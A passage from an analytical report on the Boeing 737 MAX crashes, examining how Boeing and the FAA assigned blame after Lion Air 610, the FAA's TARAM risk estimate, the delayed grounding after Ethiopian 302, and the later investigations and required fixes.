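Boeing kept to this position over the following days. Meyer (2018) described its efforts to reassure pilots, customers and staff in *Boeing 737 MAX Is Safe to Fly, Company Reassures Pilots and Customers*. Bloomberg reported in Fortune's *Deadly Lion Air Crash Sheds Light on the Dark Side* (2018) that Boeing was stressing that a procedure pilots train for should have overcome the malfunction.

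On 6 December Muilenburg told CNBC that he was "very confident" in the aircraft's safety and that Boeing had "not changed our design philosophy". The same day, according to Insurance Journal (2018), India's aviation regulator said MAX pilots should practise the suspected accident scenario in a simulator. Indonesia was also pushing for more simulator training. Both countries evidently doubted that a written reminder was enough.

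The FAA said less in public than Boeing did. The best evidence for its view of the pilots comes from a private briefing on 14 February 2019, less than four weeks before the second crash. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, spoke to DeFazio and Rick Larsen, the chairman of the House aviation subcommittee. The House Transportation Committee reports that Bahrami and his colleagues focused on blaming the Lion Air pilots and called the accident a "one-off".

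The committee cites DeFazio's later recollection of the briefing, not a transcript. The FAA officials may have meant that a miscalibrated sensor, poor maintenance and a struggling crew were unlikely to happen together again. If so, they overlooked that any bad sensor could set off MCAS. Their description also conflicted with the FAA's own December risk estimate, which predicted further crashes if Boeing left MCAS unchanged.

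Bahrami's later interview with committee staff makes the account of the briefing more believable. In December 2019, the staff asked him whether what the FAA had learned after Lion Air, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing alert, had raised serious red flags for him. "No, it did not," he answered, because the design of the flight deck "was based on pilot intervention and action". He also made clear that the FAA had regarded the MCAS redesign as the fundamental fix. He seems to have believed that the software needed changing, but that pilots could be relied on until Boeing changed it.

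### Were they "quick to blame the pilots"?

The committee found that Boeing and the FAA "were quick to blame the pilots" and slow to understand and acknowledge the danger of MCAS. The evidence that they were slow is strong, but the four main documents give less support to the claim that they were quick to blame the pilots.

| Document | Described the nose-down trim | Named MCAS | Mentioned Lion Air 610 | Compared the two crews |
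|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing bulletin, 6 November | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| FAA directive, 7 November | Yes | No | No | No |
| Boeing message to airlines, 10 November | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Boeing public statement, 27 November | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first two weeks after the crash, neither Boeing nor the FAA wrote that the crew had made a mistake. The FAA even criticised the aircraft, warning that the fault could make it difficult to control. Boeing first invited readers to doubt the crew's actions on 27 November, four weeks after the crash, through a comparison rather than an accusation. The committee claims that Boeing and the FAA blamed pilots, but several of the articles it cites for this date from April and May 2019, after the second crash. Elsewhere in its report, the committee writes that the two organisations "overemphasized" the pilots' role and underemphasized the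 design flaws, which is closer to what they published.

Omission is easier to establish, because none of the four Boeing and FAA documents mentioned both MCAS and the Lion Air crash. An airline that read all four could connect the two, and reporters soon did. But a member of the public who read only Boeing's statement of 27 November could not have known that Boeing suspected its own software and was redesigning it.

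Caution explains some of this, because KNKT had not finished its investigation and the rules left it to Indonesia to release information. Boeing ended its November statement by referring all questions to KNKT "in accordance with international protocol", but only after six paragraphs about the accident report. If Boeing was waiting for the investigation before discussing what the software had done, it should also have waited before suggesting what the crew had failed to do.

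In 2024 the NTSB enforced the usual standard against Boeing, sanctioning it for giving journalists non-public information about a door plug that had come off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. According to NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media*, Boeing had also offered opinions on the accident's cause. The 2018 statement was less clearly a breach, since Boeing drew on a report that KNKT had just published. But caution would not have required Boeing to hide the redesign, which was its own work and which it discussed with the American Airlines pilots that same day.

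Boeing and the FAA could have come to emphasise the pilots' role without looking for a scapegoat, as some outside experts did. Peter Lemme, a former Boeing engineer, told the AP that the crew had failed to recognise the problem and follow the known procedure, though he also criticised the lack of easy checks on the sensor. Boeing and the FAA had accepted years earlier that the pilot was the backup for MCAS. When the software activated wrongly and the aircraft crashed, it was easier for them to ask why the backup had not worked than whether it had ever been adequate, because they had approved the aircraft on the assumption that it was.

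In January 2019, Boeing privately told the FAA that its reasons for originally leaving MCAS out of the manual were still valid. It also proposed that training on the revised MCAS consist only of reading material.

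## The risk estimate and reviews that left the fleet flying

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that about 15 more 737 MAX aircraft would crash over the life of the fleet if Boeing left MCAS unchanged. In the same analysis, it estimated about 0.01 crashes before Boeing finished its redesign, and the FAA let the aircraft keep flying. For both estimates, it assumed that 99 crews in 100 would deal with the fault.

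### How TARAM works

The FAA made the estimate with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), which it uses when a fault turns up in airliners already in service. A draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* gives the basic formula. The agency released the draft for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025). The draft is meant to replace the 2011 edition that applied in 2018, but its guidelines for the period before a repair match the ones the FAA applied to the MAX.

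For a fault that strikes at a constant rate, an engineer multiplies seven numbers:

- how often the fault occurs per flight hour
- how many hours each aircraft flies per day
- the number of days
- the number of aircraft
- the probability that the fault, once it occurs, leads to an accident
- the share of the people on board whom such an accident would kill
- the number of people on board

The result is the expected number of deaths. Without the last number, the result is in "weighted events", where a crash that kills half the people on board counts as half an event.

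The FAA makes this calculation for two periods. The first is the rest of the fleet's life with no mandatory repair, and the result helps the FAA decide whether the fault needs correcting. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the FAA must at least issue an airworthiness directive if this result is above 0.02. The second period runs until the repair is in place, and the result helps the FAA decide whether the aircraft can fly in the meantime. The guideline for this period is 3 deaths for aircraft carrying 150 people or more, and 0.02 weighted events for smaller ones.

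The engineer also calculates the risk to one person per flight hour, the fleet's risk over the next 90 days, and the number of days before the fleet would use up its interim allowance. The allowance exists because airliners develop faults all the time, and the FAA could not ground a fleet for each one.

### Fifteen crashes, or one hundredth of one

For the MAX, the FAA assumed a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of about 30 years. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. It assumed a crash would kill everyone on board, plus five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. With the emergency directive in force but MCAS unchanged, the FAA expected 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

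The interim figures have received much less attention. They are on a form the FAA prepared for a review board in its Seattle office, which considered the analysis on 11 December. The copy in the House Transportation Committee's hearing record is a poor scan, but the interim risk appears to be listed as 2.01 deaths, against the guideline of 3, and about 0.01 weighted events, against 0.02. On the same form, the FAA described the fleet's risk as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the redesigned software.

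At a hearing a year later, Peter DeFazio, who chaired the committee, asked why the FAA had not grounded the aircraft once it had this analysis. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, agreed that the analysis showed an "unacceptable level of risk" but said the agency had begun to act, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

Under the FAA's method, though, the estimate of 15 crashes meant only that Boeing had to change MCAS, which the FAA already intended to require. Whether the aircraft could keep flying that winter depended on the much smaller interim figure, which was within the guideline. The FAA therefore followed its analysis when it left the fleet flying. Boeing made this point in its defence, telling Fox Business that the timetable for the fix was "fully consistent with the FAA's analysis and established process" (*Boeing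 737 allowed to fly after first deadly crash despite FAA concerns*).

An FAA spokesman also said that such analyses often overstate risk to be on the safe side. The FAA tells engineers in its draft handbook not to do this, because inflated figures could divert money and staff from worse problems. The MAX estimate was on the safe side only if crews performed as well as the FAA assumed.

### What the assumption about crews was worth

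The arithmetic below is illustrative. It starts from the FAA's published totals and shows how much the result depends on the crews.

If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, the total is 144,000 aircraft-years. Fifteen crashes in that time would be one per 9,600 aircraft-years, or a crash risk of roughly 1 in 10,000 for each aircraft each year.

The two crashes were 132 days apart. In that time the fleet grew from 246 to 387 aircraft, averaging about 310. Together they flew for 310 × 132 ÷ 365 = 112 aircraft-years. At the FAA's rate, the expected number of crashes was 112 ÷ 9,600, or about 0.012. This is close to the FAA's interim figure, although the two figures may cover different numbers of days.

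TARAM multiplies its inputs, so the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail. By then, two crews had faced the fault and one had crashed. If half of all crews would fail instead of one in 100, the expected number of crashes is 50 times higher, or about 0.58. If crashes are independent of one another, that means a 44 percent chance of at least one (1 − e^(−0.58)).

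The last column of the table applies the guideline of 3 deaths to the 246 aircraft flying in early November 2018. At the FAA's rate, a fleet of that size would have about five deaths a year.

| Crews who fail | Expected crashes in 132 days | Chance of at least one | Days until 246 aircraft reach 3 expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.012 | 1 percent | 220 |
| 5 in 100 | 0.06 | 6 percent | 44 |
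| 10 in 100 | 0.12 | 11 percent | 22 |
| 25 in 100 | 0.29 | 25 percent | 9 |
| 50 in 100 | 0.58 | 44 percent | 4 |

Counted from 3 December 2018, the 220 days end in July 2019, the month by which the FAA expected Boeing to have a fix. That may be a coincidence, but the length of the period depended on the assumption that one crew in 100 would fail. Assuming that half would fail would have given Boeing less than a week, which in practice would have meant grounding the fleet.

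These figures have wide margins of error because they rest on only two flights. By the usual 95 percent standard, one failure in two attempts is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1 percent to 99 percent. Later crews would also have instructions that these two had lacked, so the FAA had some reason to expect them to fail less than half the time. But a rate of 1 in 100 was barely compatible with the evidence. If the FAA was unsure, it could have used 5 or 10 in 100, either of which would have cut the time available to weeks.

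The assumption that the fleet stays the same size matters less. The Columbian puts the fleet's life at 30 to 40 years, and using 40 years instead of 30 lowers the 44 percent figure to 35 percent. If the 30 years include the time Boeing needed to build all 4,800 aircraft, the fleet would fly fewer aircraft-years, and the risk in each would be higher.

After the second crash, an FAA engineer made a preliminary estimate that the risk of another was more than 13 times the guideline, according to NBC San Diego. An FAA official translated this into a 25 percent chance of an accident within 60 days. The calculation used here gives a similar figure of 28 percent for 387 aircraft over 60 days if half of crews fail.

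The FAA's other main input, how often a sensor would fail, looks better in hindsight. Fifteen crashes at a rate of one per 100 encounters with the fault implies 1,500 encounters over the life of the fleet, or about 1.2 in the time between the two crashes. The only known encounter in that period was the Ethiopian flight. A single event cannot confirm a rate, but it gives no sign that the FAA had badly underestimated sensor failures. The FAA expected about one more crew to face the fault before March, and it was relying on that crew to prevent a crash.

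### Where one in a hundred came from

The FAA has not publicly explained why it chose 1 in 100. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he reached the same number in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how likely a crew was to mishandle a certain failure, and their answers varied hugely. He took an average, drew on his own 35 years of work with flight controls, and settled on 1 in 100. He said that TARAM "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative".

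A figure chosen this way may still be the best available, but the interim estimate for the MAX left little room for error. If 2.01 deaths is the correct reading of the form, a failure rate of 1.5 in 100 instead of 1 in 100 would have raised the estimate to the guideline of 3. No group of experts could tell those rates apart for an emergency that only two crews had ever faced. Boeing also had evidence that the FAA lacked, from the 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

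For such cases, the FAA's draft handbook now recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values for the doubtful input, especially if it concerns human reliability, if an accident would be severe, or if the result is above two-thirds of the guideline. The MAX estimate met all three conditions, though it barely met the last.

Congress ordered an independent review of TARAM after the crashes. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that neither the TARAM handbook nor the related FAA order explained how decision-makers should account for uncertainty. The review panel made 13 recommendations, including independent peer review of the analyses and measuring how crews actually perform. It also learned that the FAA had only one recognised TARAM expert left and no formal TARAM training course.

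The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel, so the review shows that the method was weak but not how the FAA used it for the MAX. Nobody outside the agency has been able to check whether its engineers considered a worse failure rate and rejected it.

### Two reviews that found no violation

While one part of the FAA estimated the danger from MCAS, Boeing and another part of the FAA checked whether Boeing had followed the rules when it certified the system.

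Boeing presented its findings to the FAA on 17 December 2018. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, it acknowledged several gaps in its work:

- Its assessment of single and multiple failures identified false angle-of-attack data but did not analyse it. Boeing attributed this to "Engineering judgment".
- It completed that assessment before making MCAS more powerful, and did not repeat it afterwards.
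- Its table of hazards still gave the preliminary limits on MCAS, not the limits in the certified design.
- It did not use the simulator to test the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other, because it considered the combination extremely improbable.

Boeing concluded that neither these gaps nor the removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual broke FAA rules or its approved process.

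The FAA office that supervises Boeing began its review in January 2019, almost two years after the agency had certified the aircraft. About 45 people there oversee a 1,500-member Boeing unit that does certification work on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general later described the review as the FAA's first detailed analysis of MCAS, and the first time the agency had a full picture of how the system worked.

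The reviewers finished a draft on 8 February and found no noncompliance. They noted that some of Boeing's evidence was in emails and internal documents that nobody could trace from the certification plans, and that the FAA had accepted certain assumptions from Boeing. They listed these as opportunities for improvement that "do not require corrective action". FAA managers were still reviewing the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed. An employee opened and printed it the next day, but the FAA never completed it, saying that events had overtaken it.

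Both reviews may have been right about compliance. A manufacturer shows compliance using methods and assumptions that the regulator accepts, and one of those assumptions was that pilots would respond to a runaway stabilizer within seconds. Checking whether Boeing applied that assumption correctly does not test whether it is true. The rules also barely covered systems like MCAS. The international panel of regulators that examined the MAX's certification noted that MCAS moved the stabilizer to change how the control column felt, a use the regulations were not written for.

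Boeing's own documents show that an aircraft could comply with the rules and still be unsafe. On 15 November 2018, its Safety Review Board judged that there was a greater than one in a billion chance per flight of losing an aircraft because a crew responded wrongly to a bad sensor. One in a billion is about the limit for a catastrophic failure. In a presentation printed in the hearing record of the House Transportation Committee, the board also warned that repeated MCAS movements could overpower the control column if pilots did not fully reverse them. In another presentation a month later, Boeing told the FAA that it had broken no rule by treating repeated activation as no worse than a single one. Boeing was defending what its employees had believed in 2016, although its understanding of the aircraft had changed by the time of the board's review.

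The FAA had already declared an unsafe condition and wanted a redesign, but the finding that MCAS was compliant made it easier to treat the redesign as an improvement to an acceptable aircraft instead of an urgent repair to a dangerous one. In a letter of 13 December, the FAA called the new software "system enhancements" and asked Boeing to propose training for it. Boeing replied in January, proposing only reading material. It wrote that the MCAS differences between the old 737 and the MAX did not affect "pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety".

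The FAA official in charge of MAX training standards doubted that the new software qualified for training by reading alone, which is meant for changes that remain safe even if a pilot never sees the information or forgets it. On 1 March 2019 the FAA still agreed to evaluate Boeing's proposal, but warned the company that it was proceeding at its own risk. The simulator tests were scheduled for 13 March, and the FAA grounded the aircraft that day.

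DeFazio later asked the FAA whether a certification process must be flawed if an unsafe aircraft can pass it. The agency answered that the process was well established and had helped make airliners steadily safer for 50 years, although its rules and guidance needed periodic updates. That record is a good reason to trust the process for familiar designs, but a weaker one for a new kind of system that has already been involved in a crash.

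### Six weeks, then seven months

Relying on pilots was easier to justify if the wait for changes to the plane would be short. The six weeks that Boeing had mentioned to American Airlines' pilots would have ended in early January. The FAA's December analysis allowed the wait to last until July 2019. The day after the second crash, the FAA expected to make the changes mandatory by April.

Boeing had therefore missed its informal estimate by at least two months when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed, but the FAA's deadline was still four months away. This matters for judging the FAA's decision because the crash happened within the period the agency had considered safe.

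Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes, each with the software it had decided to replace. In the TARAM formula, the expected number of crashes rises in proportion to the number of aircraft, so an average fleet of 310 instead of 246 raised it by about a quarter.

Stopping deliveries would have been a smaller step than grounding the fleet and would have left most of the risk in place, but it would have cost Boeing money every week until the redesign was finished. Boeing instead kept delivering aircraft while airlines and their passengers bore the risk of delay.

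### Ali Bahrami's account

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, also defended the decision to wait in his December 2019 interview with committee staff. He said work on the MCAS redesign had started right after the first accident. When the staff said he had decided the changes could wait while the aircraft flew, he answered, "Yes, we did." When they added that he had been relying on pilots to prevent a catastrophe, he said this was true of many other situations, because "Pilots are part of the system".

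He had a point, since airlines also rely on crews to handle an engine failure on takeoff. But pilots practise engine failures in simulators until the response is routine, and the FAA had not required them to practise for an MCAS failure.

Bahrami also seems to have known little about the estimate behind the decision. He told the staff he was familiar with TARAM but not with the details of the MAX analysis, though he believed his colleagues had "used the process the right way". He said he had relied on his team and could not recall discussing the MAX with anyone at Boeing between the two crashes. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found emails in which a Boeing vice president, Beth Pasztor, asked him on 24 January 2019 to talk briefly about Lion Air. They arranged a call for the next day, but it is unclear whether it took place. The FAA later told DeFazio that Bahrami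 had communicated regularly with Boeing on safety during those months.

A senior official cannot check every calculation, and forgetting one call does not prove concealment. It matters more that nobody has established which senior officials saw the prediction of 15 crashes, though the Seattle board saw it. The committee asked the FAA who else had known about it, and the FAA did not say. The inspector general later recommended that the agency document how it makes decisions such as whether to ground a fleet, and the FAA agreed, according to HSToday.

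### "We really didn't know what the root cause" was

At the December 2019 hearing, DeFazio asked Dickson whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX after the TARAM analysis. Dickson, who had not yet joined the FAA when it decided to keep the fleet flying, replied that the agency was a "data-driven organization" and that no number of accidents was acceptable. He then said that, with the information available at the time, "we really didn't know what the root cause of the accident" was.

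This was formally correct because KNKT was still investigating. If the crash had required a rare combination of poor maintenance and poor flying, grounding every MAX could have looked excessive.

Dickson's later written answers to the committee weakened this defence. He confirmed that the FAA had chosen a design change before it completed the risk analysis. He also wrote that, after the Lion Air accident, the agency knew a faulty sensor had sent false information to the flight control computer, which had then trimmed the nose down through MCAS.

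The FAA did not need to know the remaining causes of the crash to estimate the danger to other aircraft. It was already studying the right fault, as its analysis was titled "Maneuver Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) response to Angle of Attack (AOA) failed high". But it lacked a reliable figure for how often crews would fail to control that fault, and the accident investigation was unlikely to provide one. The FAA could have sought one by giving ordinary airline crews a false sensor reading and all the alerts that came with it in a simulator, without telling them beforehand.

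## The second crash, the grounding and the later verdicts

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 were the first pilots known to face an MCAS fault after Boeing and the FAA issued instructions for handling one. They followed the main instruction and switched off the electric trim 38 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabilizer. The aircraft still crashed, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

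### Flight 302, step by step

*Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau (EAIB), reconstructs the flight from its recorders and air traffic control data. The captain, 29, had flown more than 8,100 hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer, 25, had flown 361 hours in total.

At 8:38:44, shortly after liftoff, the left sensor's reading jumped and the captain's stick shaker started. His speed and altitude readings began to fall below the first officer's. The captain lowered the nose from 15 degrees to about 7 or 8 and tried to engage the autopilot. The first two attempts failed, and after the second he asked, "what's going on?" The third succeeded at 8:39:23, about 1,000 feet above the ground.

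The autopilot was also using the false reading. The aircraft's computers had calculated a minimum safe speed well above the aircraft's speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate and moved the stabilizer from 5.6 units to 4.6. At 8:39:45 the captain called for the flaps to be retracted. Eleven seconds later the autopilot disconnected itself, with the aircraft descending at about 1,400 feet per minute. By 8:40:00 the flaps were up, and MCAS started.

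| MCAS starts | Duration | Stabilizer trim | What the pilots did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:40:00 | 9 seconds | 4.6 to 2.1 units | Trimmed nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 8:40:22 | 7 seconds | 2.3 to 0.4 units | Trimmed nose-up for 9 seconds, to 2.3 units, then used the cutout switches |
| 8:40:43 | – | No movement | The switches were already at "cutout" |
| 8:43:21 | 5 seconds | 2.3 to 1.0 units | Pulled on the columns, with no further trim recorded |

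The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain told him to go ahead. The switches worked as Boeing and the FAA had promised, and the third MCAS command did not move the stabilizer. But the stabilizer was stuck 2.3 units further nose-down than before MCAS started. The aircraft was flying at 332 knots with its engines still near takeoff power.

Both pilots pulled on their columns. When only one of them pulled, the nose sank. At 8:41:21 the speed passed 340 knots, the aircraft's limit, setting off an overspeed warning that lasted for the rest of the flight. At 8:41:47 the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try it by hand. Nine seconds later he said that was not working either.

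The hand-turned wheel moves the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. Air flowing over the tail resists this movement, more strongly at higher speeds. Pulling back on the column adds more resistance, because the raised elevators load the stabilizer they are attached to. A pilot can make the wheel easier to turn by briefly easing off the column, but on flight 302 that would have put the aircraft into a dive. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, a summary of the Ethiopian findings, the investigators recognised that turning the wheel would have required too much force and taken too long.

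The crew held the nose up this way for two and a half minutes, pulling with an average force of 94 pounds. They asked to return to the airport. They also reviewed the warning lights and noticed one for the left "alpha vane", the angle-of-attack sensor, but nothing on the recording suggests they connected it to the trim.

At 8:43:04 the captain said that pulling together was not enough, then said, "put them up." The voice recorder picked up a click like the sound of the cutout switches returning to normal. The aircraft was about 6,200 feet above the airfield. Two brief presses of the electric trim raised the stabilizer slightly. Five seconds after the second press, MCAS ran again. The pull on the columns eased, and in three and a half seconds the nose went from roughly level to almost 8 degrees down. When the recorders stopped, the aircraft was descending at more than 33,000 feet per minute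 with its nose over 40 degrees down.

### Why the instructions were not enough

The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches faster than the Lion Air crew who landed safely on 28 October, but they still took far longer than the four seconds in the FAA's guidance. By the time they flipped the switches, the aircraft was badly out of trim.

The order of the steps mattered as much as the speed. Boeing's November bulletin warned that the stabilizer could reach its limit unless pilots fully reversed each movement and cut the power with both switches. The FAA's directive noted that pilots could use the electric trim to relieve the force on the column before cutting the power. Neither document listed this as a numbered step that a crew had to complete first. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, pointed out that the captain's nine seconds of trimming undid the second MCAS activation but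 left the first almost untouched. The electric trim moved the stabilizer by about 0.2 units per second, so he needed roughly another eleven seconds of trimming before the first officer cut the power. With the stick shaker running and a ground-proximity warning sounding, a crew would understandably go straight to the switches that the FAA had told them to use.

The engines' high thrust made things worse. The automatic throttle should have reduced power for the climb, but the false reading had corrupted the data it needed, so it left the engines at takeoff thrust. EAIB found that the pilots got no explicit alert about this. Slowing down would have made both the column and the wheel easier to move. Pilots are supposed to watch their speed whatever the automation is doing, but this crew did not reduce power even after the overspeed warning began.

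The captain repeatedly tried to engage the autopilot, contrary to the procedure for a stick shaker, but he may have had a reason. The title of Boeing's bulletin said that the fault occurred "During Manual Flight Only", and MCAS could not act with the autopilot on. SKYbrary notes that the training manual also recommended using automation to reduce workload in an emergency. Nobody knows whether the captain had either document in mind.

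Regulators had required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. Ethiopian Airlines distributed the instructions through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA objected that the airline could not tell from this whether pilots had read and understood them.

The crash therefore undermined the directive as an interim safety measure by showing that a crew could know the procedure, identify the right switches and use them, and still lose the aircraft. The FAA's risk estimate had assumed that, with the directive in force, 99 crews in 100 would control the fault. Three crews were now known to have faced the fault, and two of them had crashed.

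### Three days in March

Ethiopian Airlines stopped flying its MAX aircraft straight after the crash. On 11 March China became the first country to order its airlines to do the same. By the next day, countries including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Malaysia and Singapore had also acted, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

The FAA wanted evidence before grounding the plane. In its notice of 11 March, it acknowledged reports of similarities with the Lion Air crash but wrote that it had no data to draw a conclusion. On the evening of 12 March, Dan Elwell, its acting head, said that a review of the fleet's record "shows no systemic performance issues" and that the review provided no basis for a grounding. He added that no foreign regulator had supplied data that would justify one.

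Canada grounded the 737 MAX on the morning of 13 March, citing satellite tracking data. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the House Committee that Boeing's Beth Pasztor asked for an urgent call that day and showed the FAA the flight paths of the two crashed aircraft laid over each other. Boeing also reported that its investigator in Ethiopia had found a flap actuator, which moves the flaps, in the retracted position. This indicated that the flaps were up, as they had to be for MCAS to operate. Bahrami said he walked to Elwell's office and told him, "we need to ground the fleet." The FAA issued the order at 3 p.m.

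This evidence was weaker than the evidence the FAA had held since November about flight 610, where it knew that MCAS had run. The FAA did not yet have the Ethiopian flight recorder data, and the flap actuator showed only that MCAS could have run.

So the FAA grounded the MAX because the second crash showed that the protection it was relying on had failed, not because it finally understood the mechanism. The crash also undermined the explanations that had made the first one look unrepeatable. Ethiopian Airlines had different mechanics, its aircraft was four months old, and its pilots had the instructions that the Lion Air crew had lacked.

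By a rough calculation, both crashes should have moved the FAA away from its assumption that one crew in 100 would fail to control the fault. After the first crash, the record was one crash in two encounters with the fault, which was about 25 times as likely if half of all crews failed as it was under the FAA's assumption. On the same comparison, a second crash with the same cause was about 37 times as likely. In November, though, people could still blame the first crash on an unusually bad repair and an unusually weak crew.

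The regulators also differed in what they did by default while waiting for an explanation. China and the European countries stopped flights, and the FAA let them continue. The FAA's approach protects airlines from groundings based on rumour, and two crashes of the same aircraft type can have unrelated causes. But it was poorly suited to the MAX, which had a known unsafe condition, a redesign in progress and a temporary protection that might have just failed.

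### Blame after the second crash

On 4 April Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, announced the preliminary findings. She said that the pilots had followed all of Boeing's safety procedures and that Boeing should review its system, according to HeraldLIVE's *Investigators confirm Boeing 737 Max’s automated commands pushed nose down* (2019). The same day Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, acknowledged that false sensor data had activated MCAS on both flights and said Boeing was responsible for removing the risk.

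By the end of the month Muilenburg was talking about the pilots again, telling reporters after Boeing's annual meeting that crews had in some cases not "completely" followed the procedures. Elwell told the House aviation subcommittee on 15 May that the Ethiopian crew had let their speed build up and turned the electric trim back on, contrary to the FAA's directive. At the same hearing Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the full committee and a pilot himself, argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the failure. According to a CNN headline that the House Committee cites, the American Airlines pilots' union called it "inexcusable" for Boeing to blame the crews.

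Muilenburg and Elwell were closer to the facts than the minister. The procedure told crews to leave the stabilizer trim cutoff switches off for the rest of the flight, and this crew evidently turned them back on. But they did so after holding a heavy control column for two and a half minutes and finding that the manual trim wheel, the procedure's alternative, would not help. In his criticism, Elwell did not say what they should have done at that point.

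Graves's claim was harder to support. No American crew had experienced the fault in flight, and John Cox, the accident investigator who testified that December, knew of Western pilots who had struggled with it in simulators. The argument also had much less practical importance by May. In November, blaming the crew had helped justify keeping the aircraft in service, but the MAX was now grounded, and the dispute was about who was responsible for the deaths and how much training pilots would need before it flew again.

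### Ethiopia's conclusions and the American and French replies

Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. SKYbrary lists ten contributing factors from the report, none of which concerns a mistake by the crew. They cover the design of MCAS, Boeing's hazard assessment, the missing AOA DISAGREE alert, what Boeing had told and taught pilots, and its failure to address safety questions from Ethiopian Airlines.

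The NTSB had sent comments on a draft and expected Ethiopia to attach them, as international rules require. When Ethiopia did not, the agency published them itself, a step that NTSB (2022) described as unusual. The BEA then published its own comments. Both agencies accepted that MCAS had contributed to the crash but complained that Ethiopia had left out other contributing factors.

| | Ethiopia | NTSB | BEA |
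|---|---|---|---|
| MCAS | The only probable cause | A cause | A cause |
| Crew | No contributing factor | Too little electric trim and poor control of thrust, a cause | Missed procedures, insistence on the autopilot, too little trim and no reduction in thrust |
| Airline | No contributing factor | Failed to prepare crews for the fault | Relied on Logipad alone to pass on new information |
| Sensor | Electrical faults | Struck by an object, probably a bird | Struck by an object, probably a bird |

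The American and French case on the sensor is stronger. The BEA cited wind-tunnel tests, modelling and an analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, all of which indicated that an impact tore off the vane and broke its heater wires. The anti-ice warning four seconds after the fault is consistent with such an impact. The manufacturer had an interest in the finding, but Ethiopia received the results in September 2019, and the NTSB said the evidence it had supplied did not appear in the final report.

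The NTSB also called one of the Ethiopian findings misleading because it criticised the lack of information about MCAS for crews, although Boeing had described the system to airlines four months before the crash. The NTSB was right that Boeing had sent this information, but that does not establish whether a message was an adequate substitute for training.

The NTSB wrote that the crew would have been able to recover if they had managed the emergency well, using the procedures available at the time. This is consistent with the agency's 2019 finding that Boeing had made unrealistic assumptions about pilots, since a crew can have a way out that designers should not expect most crews to find. Ethiopia had a reason to be wary of the NTSB, which represented the country that designed and certified the aircraft. The BEA is harder to dismiss on those grounds. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing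 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that Ethiopia had chosen the French agency to read the recorders to keep the work independent of the American manufacturer.

The French comments are also the more useful of the two for preventing another accident. The BEA focused on the 76 seconds between the sensor failure and the first MCAS activation, during which the pilots never discussed what was wrong. It thought the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and regretted that Ethiopia had cut the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed this. It wanted to know how the airline's training had produced that response. A fault unrelated to MCAS could put another inexperienced first officer in the same position, and Ethiopia's list of causes would not help the airline prepare for it.

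The investigators of the Lion Air crash listed the crew's performance among nine factors, along with the aircraft's design, but Ethiopia's investigators left the crew's performance out. Their report made the opposite error from Boeing's November 2018 statement, which omitted MCAS.

### What the reviews found and what Boeing had to change

Several panels examined how the FAA came to certify MCAS. The broadest was the Joint Authorities Technical Review, in which experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators worked under Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. It reported in October 2019 with twelve recommendations. The panel found that the FAA had known of MCAS, but that information about it was "so fragmented" and went to such disconnected groups that its implications were hard to recognise. For example, the specialists assessing pilot training lacked information that those assessing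 the flight controls had. The panel wanted regulators to examine how a change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew, instead of checking the changed parts one by one.

A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary was less critical. It concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its established process and that the system of delegating work to manufacturers was sound, though it recommended improvements. Congress sided more with the critics and in December 2020 passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The law also gave the FAA more control over the Boeing employees who do certification work on the agency's behalf.

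Boeing's software update, which an official had expected within about six weeks of November 2018, took two years. Engineers found further problems, including a different software fault that could have caused a runaway stabilizer without MCAS, according to the House Committee. The FAA also refused Boeing's request to leave some wiring bundles closer together than the rules allowed, where a short circuit might have disabled the electric trim.

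When the FAA cleared the aircraft to return in November 2020, it required these changes:

- **MCAS** compares both sensors, activates once per event and never overpowers the column, as Boeing had announced in 2019. If the sensors disagree by more than a set amount, the computers switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight and tell the crew.
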